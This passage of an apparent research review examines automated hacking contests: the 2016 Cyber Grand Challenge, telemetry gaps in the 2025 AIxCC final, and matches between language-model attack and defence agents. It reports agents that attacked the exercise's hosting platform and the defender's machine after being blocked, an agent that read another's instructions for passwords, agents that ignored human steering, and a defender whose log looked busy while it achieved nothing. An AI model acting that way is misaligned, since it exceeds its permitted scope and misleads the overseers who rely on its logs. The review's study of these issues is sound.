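It is less clear that Rubeus gained from the honeypot. Price and colleagues call it an effective countermeasure but do not estimate the points it saved. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, reports that the code steering programs towards or away from the trap, which appears to have been flawed, crashed Rubeus's services many times and lowered their availability. In the round scores that fuzyll extracted, Rubeus earned only 744 points in round 27, when an idle system would have earned 2,800. Crashes,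 services taken offline for replacement or some other fault could explain that score. The honeypot also makes the final harder to study, as Aitel complained, because a program that checks its hardware may behave differently on the analyst's machine.

Several teams also put back doors in their patches, hidden ways in that only the author knew how to use. A system was allowed to adopt an opponent's patch as its own, and some teams had worried earlier in the programme that rivals would benefit from work they hadn't done. A system that adopted a patch with a back door would also let the patch's author in. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues confirm that Mechaphish's patches contained a back door.

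Price and colleagues learned from interviews that multiple teams had put back doors in their patches. Without the interviews, an observer could not have told whether a hole in a patch was deliberate or a mistake. No system redeployed a rival's patch that contained a back door, so none of the back doors were used. They may have deterred copying, but the organizers had no way to measure that, and teams had other reasons not to copy their rivals' patches.

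Patches could interfere with the tools used to examine them. Mechaphish's patches contained code intended to freeze or confuse analysis tools, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that this code also froze the organizers' visualization system while it was displaying an attempted attack. The visualization system used a modified version of an emulator that the code was designed to disrupt. Observers who rely on the same tools as the contestants can be affected by the contestants' efforts to disrupt each other's analysis.

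The organizers, Price and colleagues, also found no evidence that any team had exploited a flaw introduced by accident in another team's patch. This is only weak evidence that the patches were good, because the systems probably didn't search them thoroughly. Team Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches, gave them only a quick check, and knew of no team that did more. Several systems attacked Rubeus's honeypot, so they looked closely enough to find an obvious flaw, but they might have missed a subtle one.

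### Attacks as cover

A few teams launched generic attacks whenever they had no working attack for a particular service. One team's system guessed at the secret data and was right once, so a correct answer did not always mean the attacker had found a way in.

Price and colleagues note that worthless attacks still gave the victim more traffic to filter and analyse, and could hide real ones. The organizers could see all these attempts, but do not report whether any team intended them as cover or whether any defender missed a real attack because of them.

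Such cover would work less well against a defender that reran its incoming traffic and watched for actual break-ins, as Wiens describes. That defender would lose computing time but could still identify the attacks that mattered. One that only looked for suspicious connections would have far more candidates to sort through.

### Slow services with no obvious culprit

One team found a way to harm an opponent's other services as well as the one it attacked. After scoring, its attack left the broken program running in an endless loop. The opponent's services all shared one machine, so the loop took processor time from the others and slowed their responses. The opponent could then lose availability points on services that nobody had attacked. The organizers' cap on the number of attacks did not prevent this.

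The organizers saw the loops directly in the attacks. They inferred that the tactic could work because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by deploying faulty replacements. They did not measure its effect on scores. Rerunning the affected rounds without the loops might have shown that effect, if the timing measurements were steady enough.

For the victim, working out the cause was much harder. If one service's availability fell, there were at least five possible explanations:

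- an attack on a different service on the same machine
- a faulty replacement for the service itself
- a faulty replacement for another service, using up the shared processor
- a network filter, since Team Shellphish found that filters for one service could slow down others
- measurement error, since Team Shellphish also reports that the organizers' figures for identical, unpatched programs varied significantly between teams

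The referees told each system how much time and memory its patched services used and how well they worked, but not why the figures had changed. If the system looked only at attacks on the slow service, it would find nothing, because the attack responsible had come in through another service.

At least one system undid its own sound repairs without an opponent's involvement. Price and colleagues found that one of its services was using so much of the processor that sound replacements for other services appeared to perform badly. The feedback about poor performance was correct, but the system was programmed to treat it as a sign of a bad replacement, so it withdrew the sound ones and restored the original programs, along with their flaws.

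The endless loops that one team put in its attacks were the closest thing to escalation known from the final, because the harm spread from the target to other services. But there is no sign that the team was responding to anything the victim had done, and no account describes another team replying in kind. The organizers plainly did not want systems to disable each other's services, but neither their cap nor the scoring formula ruled out this method.

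### Counting the flaws

All 82 services contained planted flaws, but the machines proved only 20 vulnerable. The low total reflects the limits of the attackers and does not show that the other 62 were safe. It also reflects the breakdown of one system, Mayhem. Nighswander (2017), of the Mayhem team, reported in *CGC Wrapup Video* that Mayhem exploited 11 services but began to deteriorate around round 30. Mechaphish exploited 15, the most of any system. Since only 20 were exploited in all, the two systems must have exploited at least six of the same services.

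The organizers' two counts of the surprises among the 20 differ mainly because they measure different things. Eagle reported unintended vulnerabilities in "at least 5" of them, in a summary quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017). Thompson counted ten unplanned exploits, but four of those used planted flaws in an unforeseen way and would not belong in Eagle's count. The other six are consistent with Eagle's "at least 5", especially since that figure was preliminary.

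The difference might also come from counting flaws instead of services. Thompson and Vidas mention that two services were exploited through the same unintended flaw in a shared library. If both are among the six, there were only five distinct flaws. But Eagle's wording suggests that he was counting services, so the simpler explanation is that he gave a cautious minimum. By either count, an observer who checked only whether the planted flaws were exploited as planned would have misunderstood many of the successful attacks.

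### What the scoring rewarded

Attackers lost no points for failed attacks, so the scoring gave them no reason to stop. In the record of Yan's game, Jima and Rubeus attacked in every round from 57 to 67 and never succeeded. The list of results does not distinguish random guesses from serious attempts.

A successful attack carried the risk that the victim might copy it. Price and colleagues observe that a strategy of pure attack works only if the opponent is not expected to find the attack in its traffic and send it back. Even if the victim did so, the first attacker could benefit for a while. Galactica and Xandra broke copies of Yan's game for six rounds, or more than half an hour, before Mechaphish's own attacks began to work.

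Patching was costly by comparison, because each replacement meant a round offline. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated what Mechaphish would have scored under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points |
|---|---|
| Attack, and patch only after finding an exploit for the service | 271,506 |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 |
| Neither attack nor patch | 255,678 |
| What Mechaphish actually did | 254,452 |

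By these estimates, attacking gained about 11,400 points, and patching lost about 12,600 compared with never patching. The most selective strategy would have beaten Mayhem's winning total of 270,042. The estimate for doing nothing also supports fuzyll's finding that an idle system could have come third. The estimate is lower than fuzyll's because Shoshitaishvili and colleagues assumed that once any competitor had an attack on a service, that attack would work against the idle system in every later round.

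All of these estimates rely on hindsight. A few hours before the contest began, the Mechaphish team decided that its system would patch services as soon as it could, encouraged by how well the patches seemed to work. Nobody knew then that opponents would exploit so few services. If they had exploited most of them, early patching could have been the better choice.

In the 2015 qualifying event, a system that attacked without fixing anything would have scored zero, but in the final it could earn the full 400 points for a service in a round, as long as nobody else broke that service. The constant attacks are therefore weak evidence that the machines were generally aggressive. Their builders had good reason to program them to attack, and the final did not test what the machines would have done if they had lost points for failed attacks.

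## The AI Cyber Challenge: logs from 143 hours without human access

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, was held in the summer of 2025. Seven systems built around language models received the same open-source programs, looked for flaws in them and tried to repair them. The final is useful as a test of logging, and in particular of whether people can establish afterwards which part of a system produced a result. It provides no evidence about escalation, because the systems had no means of attacking one another.

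In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organizers' database, the code of all seven systems and discussions with every team. They concluded that the logs were not enough to diagnose accurately why a system had failed on a particular flaw. Organizers and members of three competing teams co-wrote the study, and the winner, Team Atlanta, helped pay for it. These ties are a reason for some caution about how the study ranks the systems' designs. They matter less for the finding about the logs, which is awkward for organizers and competitors alike.

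### How the final worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) reported on 2 July that the company's system was competing, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August. The round lasted 142.7 hours and had seven phases, each with its own challenges. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

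Each challenge was a copy of a real program written in C or Java, such as the download tool curl or the network analyser Wireshark. The organizers had planted flaws in most of these copies. In some challenges a system had to look for flaws in the whole program, and in others only for flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed. It could submit PoVs and patches, judge whether a bug report was correct, and link submissions that concerned the same flaw. A PoV earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both amounts fell over time, reaching half at the deadline.

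lkmidas (2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes only two parties to the exchange: the organizers' server, which sent out tasks, and the system that received them. When the round opened, the organizers revoked each team's access to the cloud account its system was running in. Team Atlanta recalled that "we simply hoped" the system would run as intended.

The competition's rules kept people out, not its speed. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the average time to submit a patch as 45 minutes. An engineer would often have had time to notice that a machine had stopped working, but was prohibited from intervening.

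The entrants did affect one another's scores, because after each deadline the organizers tested every patch against the PoVs from all seven teams. An input found by one system could make another system's patch lose its points, but by then neither system could respond. Under the guide, teams also risked disqualification if their patches added new functions or evaded the organizers' crash detectors. This ruled out the back doors that teams had put in their patches in 2016.

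### Seventy planted flaws, or sixty-three

The reported number of planted flaws changed after the results came out. Carney gave it as 70 at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*), and said the systems had found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA later added an editor's note to its article, saying that the competition's administrator had reviewed the figure and settled on 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86 and 68 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, and that is the figure to use. The ACTION AI Institute, which supported one of the teams, still gives the older 77 per cent.

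DARPA's corrected article also mistakenly says that teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified. They patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80 per cent. The 68 per cent figure is the share of all 63 flaws.

The note doesn't explain what happened to the other seven. The number could have changed because, according to the scoring guide, the organizers did not fix the list of flaws in advance. They worked it out after the round by grouping PoVs that seemed to trigger the same mistake and checking them against known patches. Whether similar errors count as one flaw or several can be a matter of judgement. For example, five of the 63 are nearly identical errors at different lines of a single function in a program called shadowsocks.

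Carney's slides list 53 challenges from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues analyse 48 from 24. The difference is five unscored challenges, four of them from projects with no other challenges. The reported number of real flaws, those nobody had planted, rose from 18 at the ceremony to 25 in the study.

### What the systems had to report

The organizers' server received every submission, so they knew what each system had sent, when, and whether it worked. They relied on telemetry from the systems for anything that happened inside them. The systems sent this telemetry with OpenTelemetry, a common toolkit.

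The strictest part of DARPA's guide covers language models. DARPA considered it essential to record how the systems used them, including the inputs, outputs, durations and number of requests, and required every system to follow a detailed specification. It only encouraged teams to report more than the specification's required and optional items and to forward their ordinary log files. A system could therefore comply fully while leaving out much of what it did between requests to a model.

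This emphasis fits the telemetry's most immediate use, which was accounting. The organizers calculated each team's spending on models from its system's own reports, and they did not score anything a team submitted after exceeding its budget. The organizers had issued the access keys, so they could presumably have compared the reports with the model companies' bills, though the guide doesn't mention such a check.

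The telemetry was also meant for use in displays and later research, and to help teams improve between rounds. To get teams to take it seriously, the organizers gave each team its telemetry first after a round, and let it back into its cloud account up to seven days later. A team that had logged little would have to wait to find out what had gone wrong. This incentive must have been weakest in the scored round, because there was no later round to prepare for.

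The telemetry seems to have tracked spending well. Carney reported 1.9 million language model requests costing $82,000, and total spending of $359,000 including computing. That was about 38 per cent of the $945,000 available to the seven teams. No team exhausted its language model budget or its computing budget, perhaps partly because several systems stopped working.

Carney's slides list Shellphish, the team that had built Mechaphish in 2016, as the winner of a "Best Telemetry" award for reporting the activity of its models and of the system as a whole. The slides give no further detail on the criteria. Shellphish's new system had 53 components, so reporting on it thoroughly would have taken a lot of work, but awards of this kind carried no points, and the team finished fifth.

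### Failures seen from outside

Atlantis, the winning system, scored almost 80 per cent more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. The table shows what went wrong with each system and the source of the explanation.

| Team and system | Points | Trouble in the final | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | Failed on every challenge from one Java project | The team's own analysis |
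| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | Score levelled off after phase 3 | Hypothesis: disk filled up |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | Score levelled off after phase 4 | Hypothesis, with some support from telemetry |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | Bursts of invalid submissions | Record of submissions |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | Several faults, including a wrong budget setting for models | The team's own analysis |
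| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | Fault in submitting patches | The team's own analysis |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 9.6 | Largely inactive after the early phases | The team's own analysis |

Buttercup and RoboDuck were both competitive early on, but then their scores almost stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge in phase 3 probably triggered both failures. To test Wireshark, a system had to build 47 harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software. Each harness took up about 20.9 gigabytes, for a total of 982 gigabytes, which could crash a system that didn't manage its disk space carefully. Buttercup still found 28 vulnerabilities and applied 19 successful patches (Trail of Bits, 2025).

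The hypothesis fits Buttercup better than RoboDuck, which lasted another phase. RoboDuck's telemetry shows that during phase 3 it was still making requests to language models about a challenge from phase 1, so it was evidently failing to clean up after finished work. Leftover work might have gradually worsened the shortage, which would explain the delay, but nobody has confirmed any of this.

Atlantis produced nothing on the challenges from poi, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. These challenges contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. The only telemetry Atlantis sent during them was a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still running, so anyone monitoring the heartbeat alone would have concluded that Atlantis was working on them.

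Lacrosse's output was misleading in the opposite direction. Its team found that the machine scheduling its work had run out of memory and could not recover. After that, the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, so it would have looked very busy by number of submissions.

The scoring hid this flood almost entirely. The organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

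1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were correct. Repeated PoVs for the same flaw counted neither for nor against a team, provided they really crashed the program. Lacrosse's published accuracy is 42.86 per cent, which is three out of seven. The three were presumably one PoV, one patch and one link between them. With r = 3/7 the multiplier is 0.8934, and applying it to the 10.73 points Lacrosse had earned gives 9.59, its official score. More than 1,200 submissions had thus shrunk to one. Carney's slides even give Lacrosse an award for a PoV success rate above 95 per cent, which it may have owed to those repeats.

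Some poor results can be explained from the organizers' records, without telemetry. Before penalties for inaccuracy, RoboDuck led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. It lost 16.3 points to the penalties, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, and dropped to third. The records don't show whether the bursts came from a deliberate gamble or a defect, although Zhang and colleagues suspect a strategy of generating many patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

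### Why the logs could not explain more

One cause was that the teams chose what their systems uploaded, so an absence from the logs could mean that a component had crashed, had never started, or had run normally without reporting. The organizers had also given the teams more freedom in the final, letting them manage their own cloud installations instead of running every system in a constrained sandbox, as in the 2024 semifinal. This probably left the organizers more dependent on what each system reported about itself.

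The other cause was how the teams built their systems. Each system combined many techniques and ran them in parallel across many machines. Atlantis had eight patch-writing agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. FuzzingBrain had 23 strategies, each in a separate script. BugBuster used a single patching agent but ran it with 16 combinations of settings. As with Mechaphish in 2016, a successful patch alone did not show which component was responsible, or whether the other routes had failed or were only slower.

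The techniques for finding flaws were even harder to separate, because they used one another's output. All the teams used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. In five systems, language models wrote inputs intended to trigger a flaw, and the system passed even the failed ones to the fuzzer, which could then alter a near miss until it worked. Three systems also passed information from the fuzzer to the model.

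Suppose a model writes a file that almost crashes a program, and the fuzzer changes two bytes and succeeds. If the log lists whichever component submitted the PoV as the finder, the fuzzer gets the credit. A log that kept the ancestry of each input would show that the file began with the model. But attribution in cases like this depends partly on whether the fuzzer would have found the flaw by itself, and establishing that would take an experiment, because a log records only what happened.

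The cleanest experiment would be to remove one technique, rerun the system and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues say the most accurate method would be to move all the teams' techniques onto one platform and measure each under the same conditions. They did not attempt this because the systems were large, very different and made heavy use of paid models.

Zhang and colleagues compared teams instead. Atlantis and BugBuster both had directed fuzzing, a technique that steers the search towards a chosen piece of code, which should help when the flaw lies in a recent change. Yet on those challenges, every flaw the two teams found was also found by at least one team without it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models were doing the targeted work. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of directed fuzzing because the systems differed in so many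 other ways.

The submissions were sometimes more informative than the telemetry. In shadowsocks, three systems patched flaws for which they had no PoV, although two of those systems could write a patch only in response to a PoV. The reason is clear from the patches but would not be from a list of scores. The five flaws were the same mistake repeated through one long function, and some systems had recognized the pattern and corrected every instance at once.

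### Running simpler tools on the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues could not tell why a system had failed on a flaw, so they tried to find out how hard the flaw was. If standard tools could handle it under good conditions, a system with similar tools should have handled it too.

They searched for flaws with ordinary parallel fuzzing, with three runs and up to six hours per harness, using 8,906 hours of processor time. For patching, they used MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code and proposes a fix, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The model they chose for these tests had been trained on data up to October 2024, before the challenges existed, so it could not have memorized the answers. Two experts also checked the patches by hand, because many that passed the automatic tests were wrong.

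Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. MultiRetrieval repaired 31 and Claude Code 33, and together they covered 36. Comparing these with the finalists' results gives four groups:

| | At least one test agent repaired it | Neither test agent repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finalist repaired it | 27 | 16 |
| No finalist repaired it | 9 | 11 |

(Zhang and colleagues report the 36, the 16 and the 9. The other figures follow by subtraction, and the top row adds up to the official total of 43.)

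The nine flaws that a simple agent could repair but no finalist did are the most informative about why the finalists failed. They were probably not too difficult, since most of the finalists had comparable agents. The cause is known for one of them, a Wireshark flaw that MultiRetrieval repaired in the laboratory. Atlantis included the same agent but did not repair the flaw in the final, because its team had set a limit of 30 minutes per flaw before the contest and building Wireshark used up most of that time. The limit was meant to let Atlantis handle dozens of challenges at once.

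The same method uncovered mistakes in how the systems searched for flaws. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second execution. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that checked their own PoVs with a single run threw away valid ones. The researchers could explain this failure, which looked from outside like an inability to find the flaw, by comparing the systems' source code, the test results and the organizers' settings.

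The comparison is weaker evidence about why systems succeeded. Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and the researchers credit mainly the language models. That is convincing for Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which added little else to basic fuzzing. Atlantis added several other techniques, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the language models.

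The laboratory tests were also easier than the contest in some respects. The patching agents received a working PoV and a crash report for each flaw, whereas a finalist usually had to find the flaw first. The agents also didn't have to share a machine with dozens of other jobs or decide which patch to submit. A repair in these conditions shows that the technique could fix the flaw, but not that a contest system should have fixed it. On the other hand, longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might have added more flaws to the solvable group.

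Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only these standard techniques would have finished in the top three. That is plausible given how many finalists broke down, but nobody entered such a system, and the finalists struggled with reliability. They suggest that organizers of future contests build their own baseline systems and run them alongside the teams' systems, which would measure how well a baseline performs.

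### Rehearsals and better telemetry

The organizers expected failures, so they ran three mandatory unscored rounds before the scored one. These opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June and used a separate set of challenges in a setting that mirrored the final. Between rounds, the teams received their telemetry and could revise their systems, while the organizers corrected their own infrastructure and procedures. Zhang and colleagues considered it unrealistic to perfect the design on paper because more than 100 organizations were involved and AI was changing quickly.

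No team entered the final without rehearsing, so the benefit of rehearsing is hard to measure. All the systems started, and Atlantis scored in every phase, but stability remained the main weakness even after three rehearsals. A rehearsal exposes only the failures that its challenges trigger, so a system that handles every project in rehearsal can still run out of disk space on a larger one.

For later contests, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing telemetry for analysis from the start and recording intermediate outputs, decision traces and snapshots of the environment. Each would have helped with a case from 2025. Snapshots of disk and memory, sent at regular intervals, could have shown whether a full disk stopped Buttercup. With saved intermediate outputs, including failed inputs and rejected patches, analysts could have traced a PoV back through the fuzzer to the model that wrote the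 first version. A decision trace could have recorded that Atlantis abandoned the Wireshark patch because time ran out.

A decision trace is much stronger evidence when it records an event, such as an expired timer, than when it repeats a model's stated reason. Fuller logging would also strain a system that is already short of disk space. In 2025, teams earned no points for good logs and could lose points if logging slowed their systems, so future organizers would probably have to require fuller logs.

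### What outsiders can examine

DARPA said in August 2025 that it would publish the telemetry within weeks, and Carney gave October as the date, provided the maintainers of the affected software were informed first. A year later, AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* listed the code of all seven systems, the organizers' server software and the program that computed scores from event logs, but no telemetry. Zhang and colleagues, who had privileged access, write that DARPA has yet to officially release the competition data. An online viewer shows how the systems found the planted flaws, but daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on the five challenges based on curl, describes the information as partial.

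This is nearly the opposite of what happened after 2016, when DARPA published the machines' moves in detail but only one team released its system within the following months. Outsiders can now read how every finalist's system was supposed to work, and could run one again on the same challenges. But the new run may differ from the original, because language models can respond differently to the same request and companies withdraw old versions. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, for example, they had to use the closest release still available.

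## Controlled matches between language-model agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 matches between agents that could attack one another. The matches tested whether AI was better at attacking or defending. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The matches were 15-minute attack–defence contests on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for practising hacking. Each defending agent had the administrator's password for its own machine, while each attacking agent started with only the network address of its target. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available.

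### Attack and defence in 15 minutes

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no opponent got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If any patch counts as a success, defenders did much better than attackers. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise only about 2 per cent of the time. But if a patch counts only when the services also stay up, the defenders' rate falls to 23.9 per cent, slightly below the attackers' 28.3 per cent.

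With only 46 teams, the true difference could be anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack, so the result doesn't establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues infer from it. The two jobs are also hard to compare, since the defender started with full control of its machine. The study does show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the defender has to keep its services running.

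Availability also decided most of the matches. Twelve of the 23 were draws, and in nine of those both teams kept all 200 availability points and captured nothing. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those three both teams had captured flags of the same value, so the team with better availability won ten of the 11.

Teams that patched lost availability more often than teams that did not. In the study's results table, 14 of the 21 teams that never patched kept full availability, compared with 11 of the 25 that did. Attackers may have caused some of the losses, but defending agents frequently broke services by changing settings unrelated to any flaw. As in 2016, a team could lose more by patching its machine than by leaving it alone.

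The agents were only partly autonomous. People intervened to steer attackers away from a tool they used badly and to redirect defenders that had drifted off task. The agents did not always comply, even though the matches were short and the researchers were watching.

Each team's software logged its agents' commands, the output, the times and the agents' comments. The researchers read these logs by hand to decide who had broken in or patched something, while Hack The Box supplied the scores. They had no independent record from the machines to check the logs against and recommend that later studies collect one. When an attack failed, they sometimes could not tell whether the attacker had missed the flaw, made a mistake in carrying out the attack or done nothing, or whether the defender had stopped it. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena meant to separate attack strength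 from defence effectiveness in every round, though it tests attacks on language models instead of networks.

The 2025 paper includes only excerpts from the logs, so readers can follow one agent for several steps but not an exchange between two. The timing in the excerpts is also unreliable. One excerpt shows the start of a match but already displays the cost of a whole match. It also contains a network scan dated November 2024, six months before the date in the model's version name. The display may fill in final totals, and the clock may have been wrong.

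### Model against model

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set different models against each other. They matched alias1, a security model made by their own company, Alias Robotics, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines for 20 minutes each. Every team again had one attacking and one defending agent.

| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
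|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to rank the models. A team could also win without breaking in, because the referee checked each service once a minute and awarded 13 points if it worked. Keeping a service up for the whole match could earn a team about 260 points, more than the 200 points for the most valuable flag.

The published record is a chart of each service's status over time and the time of every flag capture. It omits the commands and the agents' reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether a service failed because of an attack or because its own defender broke it. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues blame the defenders for the frequent failures. That is plausible given the October study, but the chart alone doesn't establish it.

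In a further test on the two easiest machines, alias1 ran inside CAI, Alias Robotics' software for turning a model into an agent, against rival products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On average, CAI took 69.6 per cent of the available points and the best rivals took 42.6 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6. The paper reports that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as much as the next best agent, but that figure compares CAI's best scores from four match-ups with each rival's scores from a single match-up.

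### Advice from game theory

A second paper with the main title *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would play better with strategic advice. While an agent worked, a program turned its log into an attack graph, a map of the steps open to an intruder. The program then treated the map as a game in which the attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses where to inspect. It calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. A language model summarized the result in a short text, which was added to the agent's standing instructions and updated after roughly every 80 tool calls.

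Teams with advice played teams without it on the two easiest CAIBench machines, Cowsay and Pingpong. According to the paper, each pairing played 25 matches, but the reported percentages fit only totals between 17 and 22. The table shows the match counts these percentages appear to represent. The remaining matches were ties.

| Who received advice | Cowsay: won–lost (played) | Pingpong: won–lost (played) |
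|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 7–9 (21) | 4–5 (21) |
| Defender only | 12–6 (21) | 5–3 (20) |
| Both, separately | 9–4 (17) | 3–7 (22) |
| Both, sharing one map and all information | 8–7 (21) | 11–6 (21) |

Teams that advised only their attacker lost slightly more often than they won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that these attackers became fixated on routes that were no longer open, because an agent weighs its standing instructions more heavily than what it has just observed. If so, advice meant to keep an agent on course could stop it from noticing that the situation had changed.

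There is little evidence for this. The advised attackers' teams won 11 matches and lost 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there may be no effect to explain. The paper also cites no logs of attackers returning to closed routes. Researchers could test the idea by noting when the defender closed each route and counting later attempts to use it. *CTFExplorer* (2026), a benchmark for attacking agents, already measures how long agents persist with failed ideas.

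There is better evidence that an attacker and a defender on the same team benefit from sharing information. In 41 matches against teams with separate advice, teams that shared information won 20 and lost six. The abstract's claim of a roughly two-to-one advantage over unadvised teams is less well supported, because it comes from Pingpong and the corresponding result on Cowsay was 8–7. The paper reports only wins, ties and losses for all these matches, so readers can't follow individual exchanges or compare an agent's explanation with what it did.

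### Matches lasting hours

The most extensive network matches so far are in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026). The matches used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and some ran for up to 12 hours. The attacker faced each network first undefended and then with an active defender, apparently only once for each combination of network and defender.

In one-hour matches without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 flags on a network of 30. It captured none when each machine had its own defender or when one defender controlled them all. On the larger network, however, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, presumably to ordinary users as well. The matches did not score availability, but this defence would have been worthless under the October study's scoring.

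The longer matches used two training networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One imitated a technology company and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The defender had a map, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. In some matches it used alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that customers can run on their own computers.

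| Network | Defender | Time to detect the attacker | Machines taken | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 h | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 min | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None | – | All | About 48 h, in five sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 32 min | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
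| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | Never | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

Good monitoring data can also help an attacker who reaches it first. On the company network, the Opus defender changed the passwords elsewhere but left the default ones on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords, and the attacker got in and read them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that this defender tripled the time the attacker needed, but they compare the lengths of whole sessions. They report that in the defended session the attacker had copied the password data for every account in the company by hour 4.5, not much later than the end of the undefended session. The reduction from 11 machines to six is better evidence that the defender helped.

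The attacker never got into the healthcare and government network against either defender. The Opus defender detected the attack and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker then tried for six hours to get around the block but failed. The alias2-mini defender put its blocking rules on its own machine by mistake, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. In that match, strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out.

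The short length of the alias2-mini match may also have helped the defender. The match lasted about as long as the attacker's first session on the same network without a defender, which took just over four hours and yielded only three machines. Taking the undefended network required about 48 hours. The defender's log listed new dashboards, detection rules and response plans, which would have looked like a busy and competent defence to anyone who had only that log. The researchers could tell that these had achieved nothing because they also had the attacker's log, which the owner of a real network would not have.

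These matches are also the easiest to follow. The researchers combined both sides' logs into timelines, and the one for the successful Opus defence lists 17 actions in order. The important moves came minutes or hours apart, so a person might have noticed the factory passwords before the attacker used them. But individual events came much faster. In the 32 minutes before the Opus defender detected the attack on the healthcare and government network, the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts, more than two a second.

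While the researchers were developing the set-up, attackers that were blocked also attacked the cloud platform that ran the exercise, its management network and the defender's own machine. In another run, an attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, because both agents were working from the same computer. In response, the researchers separated the agents and declared some machines off-limits.

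This is the closest the matches came to escalation, since the attackers responded to a setback by spreading the conflict. But nobody had told them the platform was off-limits, so they didn't knowingly break a rule. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, the sequence of moves, or whether a defender's action triggered it.

### How much the makers' involvement matters

Alias Robotics staff took part in all four studies, and CAI ran the agents in each. A weakness in CAI could affect all four, so they do not independently confirm one another. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in some of the results. Balassone and colleagues end by urging defenders to adopt tools like CAI, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* presents alias2-mini as a competent defender for organizations that cannot send data to an outside provider. But on the company network, the attacker took as many machines against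 alias2-mini as it did with no defender.

Claims that the company's products beat or match their rivals deserve the most caution until someone outside the company repeats the tests. The unfavourable results, including the failed defences, the need for human help and the many ties, are more credible. Readers can check the October tallies because the paper prints the outcome of every match. All the models in these studies now have successors, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

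### Written reasoning as a kind of log

Unlike the machines of 2016, language-model agents often write down what they are trying to do. In one excerpt from the October study, a defending agent writes that a service is running in a dangerous debugging mode, then backs up the relevant file, removes the setting and restarts the service.

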